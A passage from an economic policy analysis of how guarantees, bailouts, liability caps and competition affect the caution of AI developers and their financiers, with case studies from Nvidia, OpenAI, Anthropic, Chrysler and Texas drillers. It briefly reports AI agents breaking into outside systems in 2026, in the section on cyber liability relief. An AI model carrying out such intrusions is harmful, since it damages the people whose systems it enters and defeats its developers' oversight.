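In July 2026, newspapers reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for SB Energy's planned data centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI would be the tenant. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the talks also covered about $350 billion of finance for chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% on the morning of the reports, according to *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (Axios, 2026). Investors worried that Nvidia was supporting its own sales by helping customers pay for its products.

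Nvidia signed a smaller deal on 17 August, with a limit of $105 billion. SB Energy will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, sets out what happens if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent:

1. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
2. If it cannot, it tries to sell the site.
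3. Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall, up to the limit.
4. OpenAI must repay Nvidia.

The last step may be worth little, since Nvidia would pay only after OpenAI had run out of money or stopped paying its rent. Dina also describes the guarantee as covering the value of the buildings, not the rent. Nvidia describes it more broadly in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, saying that it supports defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as the site's remaining value.

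The guarantee shrank mostly because it covers less of the campus. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, compares the new limit with the $250 billion first reported. The signed deal covers 4.25 gigawatts of a planned 8 gigawatts of computing load. If the original figure was for the whole campus, the reduced coverage accounts for about four-fifths of the cut. Nvidia has an option to support the rest, which at the same rate would bring the total to almost $200 billion.

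Nvidia's guarantee takes effect in stages as data centres open, starting in 2028, and the company's exposure then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. If demand for AI collapsed in 2027, before any of the guarantee applied, SB Energy and the investors who had paid for construction would probably lose first.

Nvidia obtained more for its promise than most public guarantors do. It will be the exclusive chip supplier for the part of the site it supports, and it announced a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026). It also bears the loss if the site cannot attract another tenant, so it has reason to choose locations carefully.

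But Nvidia has a reason to accept risks that an ordinary lender would refuse. It expects each generation of chips at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At its recent gross margin of 75%, that would leave about $112 billion to $150 billion after the cost of making the chips. Ignoring other costs, Nvidia could therefore sell one generation, later pay the full $105 billion and still come out ahead. Lucent had a similar incentive when it lent to its customers.

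The guarantee exists in case OpenAI does not pay the lease. Nvidia denies that the arrangement is circular, on the grounds that OpenAI will pay, which is true if all goes well. Nvidia has also announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, according to Fortune (2026), so some of the money they spend on its chips may have come from Nvidia.

Nvidia has also made smaller promises. It guarantees up to $3.5 billion of leases for cloud companies, and until April 2032 it must buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, one of the largest specialist cloud companies, cannot sell. That order was initially worth $6.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Excluding the CoreWeave order, Nvidia's guarantees and Broadcom's $29 billion total about $137 billion, over three times the $39 billion of recent federal loans and guarantees for power projects.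 The private promises protect deals in which AI developers are the tenants.

These deals are good evidence for the second link in the argument, that guarantees change the price or amount of finance. Nvidia writes that many developers are growing faster than their "balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support" and cannot secure such sites on their own. Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as strong, but lenders wanted its promise, which supports its claim about developers' credit. A public guarantee would probably also help developers rent more capacity than they otherwise could.

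### Anthropic's share offering as a contrast

Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's November 2026 IPO had no guarantee. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It had earlier proposed to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. The $81 billion would absorb losses before suppliers and lenders lost anything, and on its own would cover Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations for about 14 months.

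Shareholders also have a reason to pay attention. Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it. A holder of guaranteed notes would have had little reason to react to either change, as long as Broadcom looked able to pay.

Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, almost twice its reported obligations. That suggests a high charter value, which gives the owners a reason to be cautious. But Anthropic might still be unable to pay its obligations in a slump, because it cannot spend its market value, which would drop if revenue fell.

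Anthropic also relies on Broadcom's guarantee, so the contrast with OpenAI's campus is only partial. A developer can sell shares to fund its own operations and use guaranteed debt to pay for its chips. Its shareholders still lose first if the company fails, but they can control far more computing power for each dollar invested.

### Do lenders expect the government to step in?

Lenders to AI developers insist on guarantees from Nvidia and Broadcom, which suggests that they do not count on the federal government to rescue the developers. They may still hope for a rescue, since any sensible lender would want a written guarantee even if it thought one was possible.

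Nobody appears to have published an estimate of any implicit public guarantee for AI firms. The method economists used for banks could work for technology companies with widely traded bonds, but would be harder to apply to special-purpose vehicles, which have no listed shares and whose debt rarely trades.

The available evidence gives little sign that lenders count on a rescue:

- **Credit standing.** Rating agencies have openly raised banks' ratings when they expected government support. By Nvidia's account, leading AI developers still lack the credit to finance large sites themselves, so any hope of rescue has not been enough to make lenders treat them as safe.
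- **Interest rates.** Anthropic pays 9% on Broadcom's notes, a high rate for a debt that anyone expected the government to repay. But Broadcom negotiated this rate as part of a larger deal with a customer, so it is not a clean market price.
- **Company filings.** Anthropic told investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. A company would hardly advertise hopes of a bailout in a prospectus, however, so the absence of any such hope proves little.

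The autumn 2026 sell-off showed that shareholders did not believe the government would protect them from every loss. The Nasdaq share index fell by 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). But these falls do not show whether lenders felt safe, because a rescue may protect only the lenders, as many bank rescues did in 2008 and 2009.

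A better test would compare how AI companies' bonds and shares moved around news about a rescue, such as the White House's refusal of a bailout in November 2025. If bondholders had counted on help, the interest they demanded should have risen after the refusal by more than share price changes could explain. Even this test would be difficult, because OpenAI had already said it wanted no backstop, and investors may never have expected one.

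### Could lenders' losses force a rescue?

Who loses first depends largely on how much AI debt banks and insurers hold, which is hard to establish. To trace the $35 billion in Anthropic's chip deal, capefearadvisors had to combine the filings of four other companies. Nvidia plans to bring in more outside money by raising over $500 billion for AI infrastructure with Apollo, Blackstone, KKR and other financial firms.

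The amount at risk does not look large enough to force a government rescue by itself. Morgan Stanley's projection implies that big technology companies will need about $1.5 trillion from outside sources through 2028. If borrowers defaulted on a third of that and lenders recovered 60% of the defaulted amount, lenders would lose $200 billion, probably over several years. US telecoms companies owed nearly $1 trillion in 2002, about 9% of yearly national output at the time, and their lenders got no rescue. The $1.5 trillion is about 5% of yearly output now. The comparison is rough because the telecoms figure covers a whole industry's existing debt, while the $1.5 trillion covers future borrowing by the largest technology companies.

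Who bears the losses matters more than their total. Private credit funds usually restrict withdrawals, so their investors can't all take their money out at once, as a bank's depositors can. The funds might therefore lose a lot of money without being forced to sell their assets quickly. Life insurers also tend to hold debt for many years, but their losses could be harder for politicians to ignore because they would threaten people's retirement savings. Apollo and KKR both own large life insurers. If one of those insurers failed, state guarantee schemes would protect its customers up to a limit and charge other insurers for the cost.

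Banks are exposed directly through loans to projects and indirectly through loans to private credit funds. Those that insisted on an investment-grade tenant or guarantor should be safe as long as that company can pay. But this requirement shifts much of the risk to a few companies. Nvidia could currently meet its $108.5 billion of guarantees from about nine months of free cash flow. In a slump, its sales would fall, and it would also have to honour $279 billion of commitments to its own suppliers. Guarantors that look strong today could weaken at the same time as the companies they support.

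Lenders' losses alone would probably not force the US government to rescue AI developers. The case for a rescue would be stronger if a few insurers or banks turned out to hold much of the debt, or if Nvidia or Broadcom could not honour a guarantee. Even then, the government could support the bank or insurer and let the developer fail.

### How AI firms compare with earlier borrowers

In the earlier example, a full guarantee made gambling worthwhile once the debt share exceeded 56%. Special-purpose vehicles can easily exceed that level. AI developers have much less ordinary debt, though their leases and purchase contracts have some of the same effects.

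However, developers, rather than the vehicles, decide how quickly to train a model and when to release it, and developers' shareholders have no guarantee. The clearest protection in AI so far therefore goes to the lenders who finance computing power, while the owners who choose how to use it still lose first. This makes developers less likely to act recklessly in the expectation of a rescue. But guarantees can still lead them to expand faster, because lenders who feel safe will finance sites and chips they would otherwise find too risky.

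| Borrower | Debt share | Who is protected | Future profits at stake | Life of the collateral | Tendency to fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German savings banks before 2001 | About 96% of assets | Depositors, other lenders and the bank itself | Moderate, with local governments as owners | Varies with the loans they made | High, if panic spreads |
| Energy borrowers | 75% at Great Plains; up to 80% under the current programme | Lenders, and at Vogtle also the owners | Small for a single plant, large for a utility | Decades | Moderate, through energy prices |
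| C block licence bidders | Up to 90% of the bid | Owners, who could default and lose only what they had put in | Small for new companies | Long, but the price can collapse | High, after bidding against each other |
| AI developers | Low for ordinary loans, high if leases count | Mainly their landlords' lenders | Very large if growth continues | A few years for chips | High, through demand for AI |
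| AI special-purpose vehicles | High | Senior lenders, through chip makers' guarantees | Small beyond the lease | A few years for chips, decades for buildings | High, because they depend on a few tenants and guarantors |

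## Whether protection from loss makes firms less careful

Suppose a company's product has a 5% chance of causing 100 of damage to other people, and a precaution costing 2 would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution prevents 4 of damage on average, so society gains if the company takes it. But a company with only 30 to lose can pay for at most 30 of the damage. The precaution saves its owners an average of only 4% of 30, or 1.2, so they won't spend 2 on it. They would pay for it only if they had more than 50 at stake.

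Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Such a company has too little reason to prevent that harm. In Steven Shavell's model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), people who cannot pay for the damage they cause are too careless and do too much of the risky activity. For example, a driver who could not pay for a crash would drive carelessly and too often.

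Rescues and legal limits on damages both reduce what owners expect to lose in a disaster. Charter value, the future profits at stake, increases that expected loss.

| Owners' position | Expected loss in a disaster | Value of the precaution to them | Do they pay 2 for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to lose | 30 | 1.2 | No |
| 60 to lose | 60 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 60 to lose, with a 30% chance of a rescue that spares them | 42 | 1.7 | No |
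| 60 to lose, with damages capped at 20 | 20 | 0.8 | No |
| 30 of assets and 40 of future profits | 70 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 500 to lose | 100 | 4 | Yes |

Loan guarantees are not in the table because they protect lenders, whereas owners decide how careful to be. But a guarantee can still make owners less careful. Suppose the owners have 30 at stake and their lenders have 40, and a disaster would wipe out both. The precaution saves the lenders 1.6 on average, so lenders who could check the company's safety work would accept up to 1.6 less in interest if the company took it. The precaution also saves the owners 1.2, so their total gain could reach 2.8, which is enough to pay for it. Guaranteed lenders lose nothing in a disaster, so they offer no discount. Lenders without a guarantee would also offer no discount if they could not judge the safety work, or if they had first claim on a building that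 would keep its value.

### Texas oil drillers

The best evidence that liability affects safety comes from Texas, which made oil and gas drillers insure against the damage they might leave behind. A driller should seal an exhausted well with cement to keep it from polluting groundwater. This costs thousands of dollars, and the state has to pay if the company goes out of business first. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, found that the smallest companies, which together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas, left almost all the abandoned wells and committed 95% of the rule violations. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of its fines, most often because the company had closed with no assets.

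In 2001 Texas extended an insurance requirement to all drillers. Nearly all the drillers it covered bought a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay the state if the driller left damage behind. A $25,000 bond could cover up to ten wells. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of that amount a year ($250 to $625), but a company with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay 15% ($3,750) or more.

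Each company had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence. Renewal dates depended on when the company had first registered, so similar companies came under the rule at different times. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this variation to measure the rule's effects. The share of companies leaving the industry rose by five or six percentage points, from about 10%. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that 28% of the smallest fifth of companies left in 2002, up from 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Small companies also cut their output by about 5%.

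The number of unsealed wells abandoned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about 3, and the rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. Both figures compare the periods before and after the rule, so other changes could have affected them. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out that violations by large drillers barely changed, which suggests that the rule was responsible. Part of the improvement came from the worst small companies closing and larger ones with better records taking over production, which a study of only the surviving companies would have missed. The ability to escape damages through bankruptcy had kept careless companies in business.

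A company can also sell a liability to someone less able to pay for it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) describes research by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman on hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. After five years, owners were five percentage points less likely to have sealed a non-producing well if it had changed hands. Small companies were the least likely to seal the wells they bought. Some of these sales make sense for other reasons, since a small company with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer. But a large company can also sell a well to avoid paying to clean it up.

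An AI developer could do something similar by having a company with little capital operate a risky system. The special-purpose vehicles in current data centre deals do not serve this purpose, because they do not operate AI models.

### When companies cannot afford caution

Financial protection can also make a company more careful, because safety costs money. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries were more common at American companies with more debt. Injury rates also rose after sudden falls in cash flow and declined after sudden gains. The cash flow results are more persuasive, because a badly run company may have both high debt and many injuries without one causing the other.

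*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research linking low profits to poorer airline safety. It also describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company can go bankrupt either because it earns too little or because it causes an accident. The company cuts safety spending to survive if low earnings are the greater danger, but if accidents are, it may spend more on safety than a company that could pay for all the damage.

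In the earlier example, owners with 70 at stake valued the precaution at 2.8 and paid 2 for it. If they are so short of cash that spending 2 raises their chance of bankruptcy by two percentage points, the precaution costs them another 1.4 on average (2% of 70). The full cost is then 3.4, which is more than the precaution is worth to them, so they skip it. A cheap government loan that removed the added risk of bankruptcy would lead them to take the precaution again.

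An AI developer with secure funding might likewise keep a testing team that a struggling one would dismiss, but it might also spend the money on more chips. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value fell substantially as its workplace injury rate rose, so owners had a financial reason to spend extra cash on preventing injuries, whereas an AI developer's owners gain less from preventing harm to strangers.

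### Nuclear plants and capped liability

Regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies after states opened their electricity markets to competition. A regulated utility can often recover its costs from customers, as Georgia Power did at Vogtle, but an independent owner loses revenue whenever a reactor stops. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

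*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at nuclear reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures. One likely reason is that a safety problem can force a profitable reactor to shut down. This suggests that exposing owners to more commercial risk need not make them careless if accidents also cost them revenue. But the sales changed the reactors' managers as well as their finances, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of financial risk.

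The buyers kept one protection the utilities had enjoyed, a limit on what they would owe the public after an accident. Congress created it in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, after insurers and power companies made clear that they would not go ahead without government support. Reactor owners must now buy private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than the policy covers, every reactor owner in the country contributes. Together these two layers provide roughly $16 billion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes that governments often have to help with damage above such ceilings.

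Under this system, an owner pays about as much per reactor towards damage from a rival's plant as towards damage from its own. That weakens its reason to be careful but gives it a strong reason to watch its rivals. Reactor owners have shared the cost of large accidents since 1975, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that they did not set up an effective body to regulate themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They seem to have given little weight to a payment they would owe only after a disaster.

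The effect on safety of limiting liability for nuclear accidents is hard to measure because the limit covers every commercial reactor, which leaves no comparison group. The effect may be small, since the owner of a reactor that melts down also loses an asset worth billions of dollars. But a dangerous AI model could harm people around the world without damaging the data centre that runs it. Damages and penalties would then be a larger share of the developer's potential losses, so a limit on liability could weaken caution more in AI than in nuclear power.

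### Rescue or backlash after an AI disaster

The hope of government relief can make a company less careful, an effect called charity hazard, even if nobody would rescue the company after a disaster it caused. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a government may pay to contain the damage and help the victims. If the government never recovers that money, the company avoids part of the cost of its accident. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on public emergency services and funds, although this help appears to have been quite limited. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in showing that developers need insurance.

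Evidence from other disasters is mixed. The US government shares insurers' losses from terrorism without charging them in advance, and Trout cites a study that found more moral hazard among insurers under this programme than under similar ones abroad. Federal flood insurance seems to have affected homeowners' behaviour less than its poor pricing would suggest, possibly because anxious people are more likely both to buy insurance and to protect their homes.

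Trout notes that charity hazard is weaker if developers expect a regulatory backlash instead of a rescue. In the example, owners with 60 at stake skipped the precaution when they saw a 30% chance of a rescue. Suppose they also expected new rules to cost them a further 40 if no rescue came. Their expected loss would rise from 42 to 70, and they would take the precaution.

But the threat of a backlash deters carelessness less than it seems to, because new rules would probably apply to the whole industry. If a disaster led to rules that cost each of five developers 40, the developer that caused it would take into account only its own loss of 40, and not the 160 lost by its rivals. The developer that most underestimates a danger is also the most likely to release a risky system first.

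If leading AI developers are careless, it is probably not mainly because they are judgment-proof. In mid-2025, Trout estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion of liability. He thought a liability of that size would not bankrupt Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon but could bankrupt many start-ups, perhaps including OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised about four times that amount in its share offering. Much larger damage could still exceed what any developer could pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage that could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it triggered a slowdown. Courts would probably not make a developer pay for most of that wider loss.

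Trout also doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in their companies for accidents. This is a guess about two people, but research has found that founders of technology start-ups tend to be unusually optimistic and that people often treat very small risks as if they were zero. An owner who believes that the precaution cuts the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points, when it actually cuts it by 4, will value it at a tenth of its true value, even if the company can pay for all the damage.

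### The push to limit liability for cyber incidents

After AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, the US government first threatened developers and then offered them relief. President Trump formed an AI task force at the end of September. Leading developers signed a non-binding accord that endorsed outside auditors and safety precautions, and days later the Federal Trade Commission raised the possibility of legal action over unsafe products. Eastland (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

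On 12 November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Officials argued that the threat of enforcement discourages companies from sharing important information. Only a month earlier, the task force had warned developers that they had to report and fix security incidents or face consequences. Eastland's account of the non-public meeting relies on an unnamed official.

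Relief of this kind can lead companies to report more failures but do less to prevent them. Suppose regulators would fine a company 30 for a security failure and have a 50% chance of discovering one that it hides. The company expects to pay 15 if it hides the failure and 30 if it reports it, so it hides it. If the fine for a reported failure drops to 10, the company reports it, and regulators can warn others about the same weakness. But each failure now costs the company 10 instead of an expected 15, so it has a third less reason to prevent one. The policy makes people safer only if the warnings prevent more harm than the extra failures cause.

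The relief appears narrower than Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer feared. It is for companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from a Washington research institute. The relief also applies to action by regulators, so on its own it would leave most private lawsuits in place.

It is less clear whom the relief would help. Newsroom America says it is for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, whereas Eastland describes it as a way to get AI developers to report. The relief could change a developer's incentives if it protected the developer whose agent carried out an attack, but not much if it protected a hospital that reported one.

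In early December the White House turned the recommendation into a presidential memo. The memo gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting by easing companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). It also covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and an official said that companies would remain responsible for repairs and preventing a repeat (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a South Korean news report). The memo is meant to extend the protections of a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. That law was close to expiring when the task force met in November (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

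A bipartisan group of senators has called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent harm (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The privacy group EPIC, in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* (2026), opposes a separate Senate bill that would limit technology firms' liability and states' power to take action against those firms.

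The cyber measure is more directly relevant to caution than a loan for a power plant. A regulatory penalty is part of the cost of an accident, so reducing the penalty immediately lowers the value of prevention. The measure requires no transfer of money and does not appear in the federal lending figures.

### What developers' documents and decisions show

Public documents offer little evidence about what makes developers careful. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Almost none mentioned racing to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated it among the most severe risks. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger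 that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

A company that does not mention a risk may still be managing it. The study also covered only companies that were publicly listed in December 2025, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's large commitments, and the revenue targets attached to some of its funding, put it under pressure to grow. A delayed release could reduce its sales now and its funding later. At its third-quarter pace, a 5% loss of one quarter's revenue would amount to $850 million. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to release models quickly, but this does not show that it has ever shortened a safety test to do so. The pressure also comes from a lack of protection, since a company would have less to fear from a delay if the government guaranteed its bills.

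Developers' safety policies deal more with rivals than with lenders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar provision. These clauses do not prove that either company lowered its standards, but they show that both expected competitive pressure.

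Decisions about releases and staff reveal more about how careful developers are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks. According to those reports, leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded the team that studied how to control future superhuman systems. The press reports don't show how much testing each company would have done with more time or different finances.

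The evidence about companies that use AI is more direct. In a survey cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, about 60% of business leaders say they slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions, and over 90% want insurance designed for such risks. If their answers are accurate, bearing the risk made them more cautious, and insurance would probably speed up adoption.

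Many of these businesses may already have some protection without knowing it. Insurers have sold policies for cyberattacks and professional mistakes that could also cover losses from AI agents, usually without charging for the extra risk. Unlike careless Texas drillers, careless businesses pay no more for this cover than careful ones, which is a form of moral hazard that does not involve government support. Nearly half of underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for overseeing AI agents.

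### Competition as the rival explanation

Competition can make a company careless even if nobody protects it from loss and it has to pay for all the harm it causes. In the example, a company with 500 to lose valued the precaution at 4 and paid 2 for it. If the extra testing also delayed its product and lost it customers worth 3, the precaution would cost 5 in total, and the company would skip it.

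The timing supports this explanation. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported a "code red" at Google over the threat to its search business. Google was highly profitable and did not need a rescue. OpenAI disbanded its safety team in 2024. The US government did not buy its Intel shares until August 2025, and the series of energy loans began two months later. Public support that came later cannot have caused those decisions unless developers were already counting on it.

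Competition should still encourage developers to fix common faults, even if it discourages work on preventing rare disasters. Customers soon notice when a model invents facts, so a developer that fixes the problem can win business from its rivals. They cannot easily tell which of two models is less likely to help someone build a biological weapon, and that kind of safety work brings in few sales. This fits a survey cited by Trout in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The share who said "much more" was smaller when the survey's examples of such research included common problems such as biased decisions.

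Some safety research also helps rivals. If a developer pays to discover a better way to control AI models, competitors may soon copy it. Each company therefore has a reason to leave this work to others, even when all of them would benefit from it.

Public support may also make firms less careful by intensifying competition. A government guarantee can keep a weak developer competing, or let it rent enough computing power to challenge a stronger one. Its rivals may then shorten their tests to stay ahead, even though they receive no help. Similarly, the 30-country bank study found that the competitors of protected banks took more risk. There is no evidence yet that public support has had this effect in AI, because almost all the guarantees that help developers rent computing power come from chip makers.

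### What would show an effect

None of the studies or documents described above measures whether public support changes how careful an AI developer is. To find out, a researcher would need dated records for each major release, showing how long the developer tested the model, how many people and how much computing power it assigned to safety, and whether it delayed the launch to fix a problem. The researcher would also need to know what protection the developer had at the time, including guarantees that covered its landlords' debts.

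A test would need the protection to change for a reason unrelated to safety or competition, as it did when Texas drillers' licences came up for renewal. A lending programme that ran out of money partway through a list of approved applicants could provide one. The December memo might provide another, because agencies will probably adopt their new policies at different times over the following year. A researcher could compare companies whose regulator had already offered relief with similar companies still waiting for it.

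The comparison would need a measure that did not depend on companies' own reports, such as how quickly they fixed weaknesses found by outside researchers, because relief could increase the number of reported incidents by making companies either more honest or more careless. One unusual release could also decide the result, since there are only a handful of leading developers. Cloud companies and businesses that use AI agents would make a more reliable sample because there are more of them, but they do not decide when to release a new model.

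Collecting the records could change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the government made them report those emissions. If developers had to start publishing their testing times in the same month that a guarantee began, the publicity could make them more careful and hide any carelessness the guarantee caused. The records would therefore need to begin well before the support changed.

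## Which terms of support could limit risk taking

A government can support AI infrastructure without waiting for such records if it writes terms that leave owners and lenders with something to lose, or that make payment conditional on certain precautions. In the earlier example, a free guarantee of the whole debt gives the owners a net gain of 8 from the safe project and 25 from the gamble. A financial term limits risk taking if it removes the owners' extra gain from the gamble.

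### Fees that follow the risk

A fee equal to a guarantee's expected cost keeps public support from making finance cheaper, because the borrower pays for its protection. But the guarantor has to be able to assess the risk and keep monitoring it after setting the fee.

Matching premiums to risk takes a lot of work. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactor owners' liability for accidents, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and uses a rating from those inspections to set premiums, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout, the paper's author, expects funds of this kind to produce the worst moral hazard, but he bases that ranking on theory.

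The US government undercharged when it rescued the car maker Chrysler, which lost $1.1 billion in 1979. Congress authorised guarantees for up to $1.5 billion of loans and required a fee of at least 0.5% a year, plus compensation for the risk (Bickley, 2008, *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979*). Chrysler paid 1%, or about $12 million a year on the $1.2 billion it borrowed. Reason's *Lemon Aid* (1983) argued that even 4% would have been a conservative price, which would have added $36 million a year.

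A guarantor of data centre debt could base its fee on things it can check, such as how much the owner has borrowed and how many years of rent a financially strong tenant has promised. It would do better to raise the fee for the owner's choices, like taking on more debt, than for bad luck, like losing a tenant, because a sharp increase after a tenant leaves could cause the owner to default.

### Leaving losses with lenders and owners

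A partial guarantee keeps some of the lender's money at risk, so it too weakens the link between support and cheap finance. In the example, the interest rate alone deters the owners from gambling only if the guarantee covers less than about a fifth of the shortfall. The lender's risk also depends on who absorbs losses first. Suppose the government guarantees 80% of the loan of 90, and the failed project leaves a shortfall of 50. If the lender and the government share the shortfall in proportion, the lender loses 10. If the lender must absorb the first losses, up to the unguaranteed 20% of the loan, it loses 18. The owners would still gamble if they could, but the lender has almost twice as much to lose, and so more reason to inspect the project or forbid the gamble in the loan contract.

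Chrysler's existing lenders had to take losses as part of the rescue. The company paid off more than $600 million of debt at 30 cents on the dollar and converted nearly $700 million more into shares that paid no dividends, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust*. Lenders to other struggling companies could see from this that a rescue might not repay them in full. A similar rule for AI would make chip lenders and suppliers with fixed contracts accept less than they were owed before a developer received public money.

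A larger owner stake works more directly, since the owners in the example play safe once debt falls below 56. In the 1996 auction of mobile phone licences, bidders who had paid only 10% in cash defaulted on a huge scale, which is the best evidence that small stakes matter. But the stake has to be the owners' own money. If a parent company with no other assets borrows 40 and puts 50 into the project, its shareholders are risking only 10.

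The money also has to stay in the company, so a lender could forbid a data centre's owner to pay dividends until it has repaid a set share of the debt. US airlines received public aid after the attacks of September 2001 and again in the 2020 pandemic. In the decade before the pandemic they spent 96% of their free cash flow on dividends and share buybacks, according to the Open Markets Institute, which infers that they were counting on another rescue. They may instead not have foreseen a pandemic, but either way they had kept little of that cash to absorb a shock.

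The government can also ask for a claim on the sponsor's other assets. The table shows how this and two kinds of public shareholding would change the owners' choice.

| Term added to a free guarantee of the full debt | Owners' net gain, safe | Owners' net gain, risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 25 | Risky |
| Claim on up to 20 of the sponsor's other assets | 8 | 15 | Risky |
| Claim on up to 40 of the sponsor's other assets | 8 | 5 | Safe |
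| Government receives 20% of the shares for nothing | 4.4 | 18 | Risky |
| Government receives 20% of any payout above 18 | 8 | 19.8 | Risky |
| Government receives 70% of any payout above 18 | 8 | 6.8 | Safe |

A claim on other assets deters the gamble once it exceeds 34. It would mainly keep protection from making the owners careless, because they could no longer walk away as the owners of the Great Plains gas plant did. It is most useful against a sponsor whose other businesses do not depend on AI. A utility with many power plants can repay a loan after its data centre customers disappear, but a slump that empties a developer's data centre will also hurt its other business.

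Sponsors can also move assets out of reach, much as Texas oil companies passed old wells to weaker owners. Under the Chrysler law, a federal board had to approve any sale of assets worth more than $5 million, and the government's claims ranked ahead of other debts unless the board waived that ranking.

### Public shares and the pull towards a rescue

Giving the government free shares reduces the owners' payout by the same proportion whichever project they choose, so it does not make the safe project more attractive. Selling shares to the government can help if the company uses the money to borrow less. Warrants work differently because they reduce the owners' payout only when outcomes are good. In the example, warrants would have to take about two-thirds of the payout above the safe level to make the owners choose the safe project.

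Chrysler gave the government warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each. It repaid its guaranteed loans years early, and in September 1983 it bought the warrants back at auction for $311 million. The fees that Reason said were missing would have brought in only $108 million over three years, so taxpayers did well. But the warrants would have been worthless if Chrysler had failed, which is when the government would have needed the money.

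The Reagan administration also helped Chrysler by negotiating limits on Japanese car exports, announced in May 1981, which allowed American car makers to raise their prices. Bickley reports that some critics credit these limits with Chrysler's recovery. The government stood to gain from that recovery as both guarantor and holder of the warrants, but Ford and General Motors had lobbied for the limits too, so the warrants may have played no part in the decision to negotiate them.

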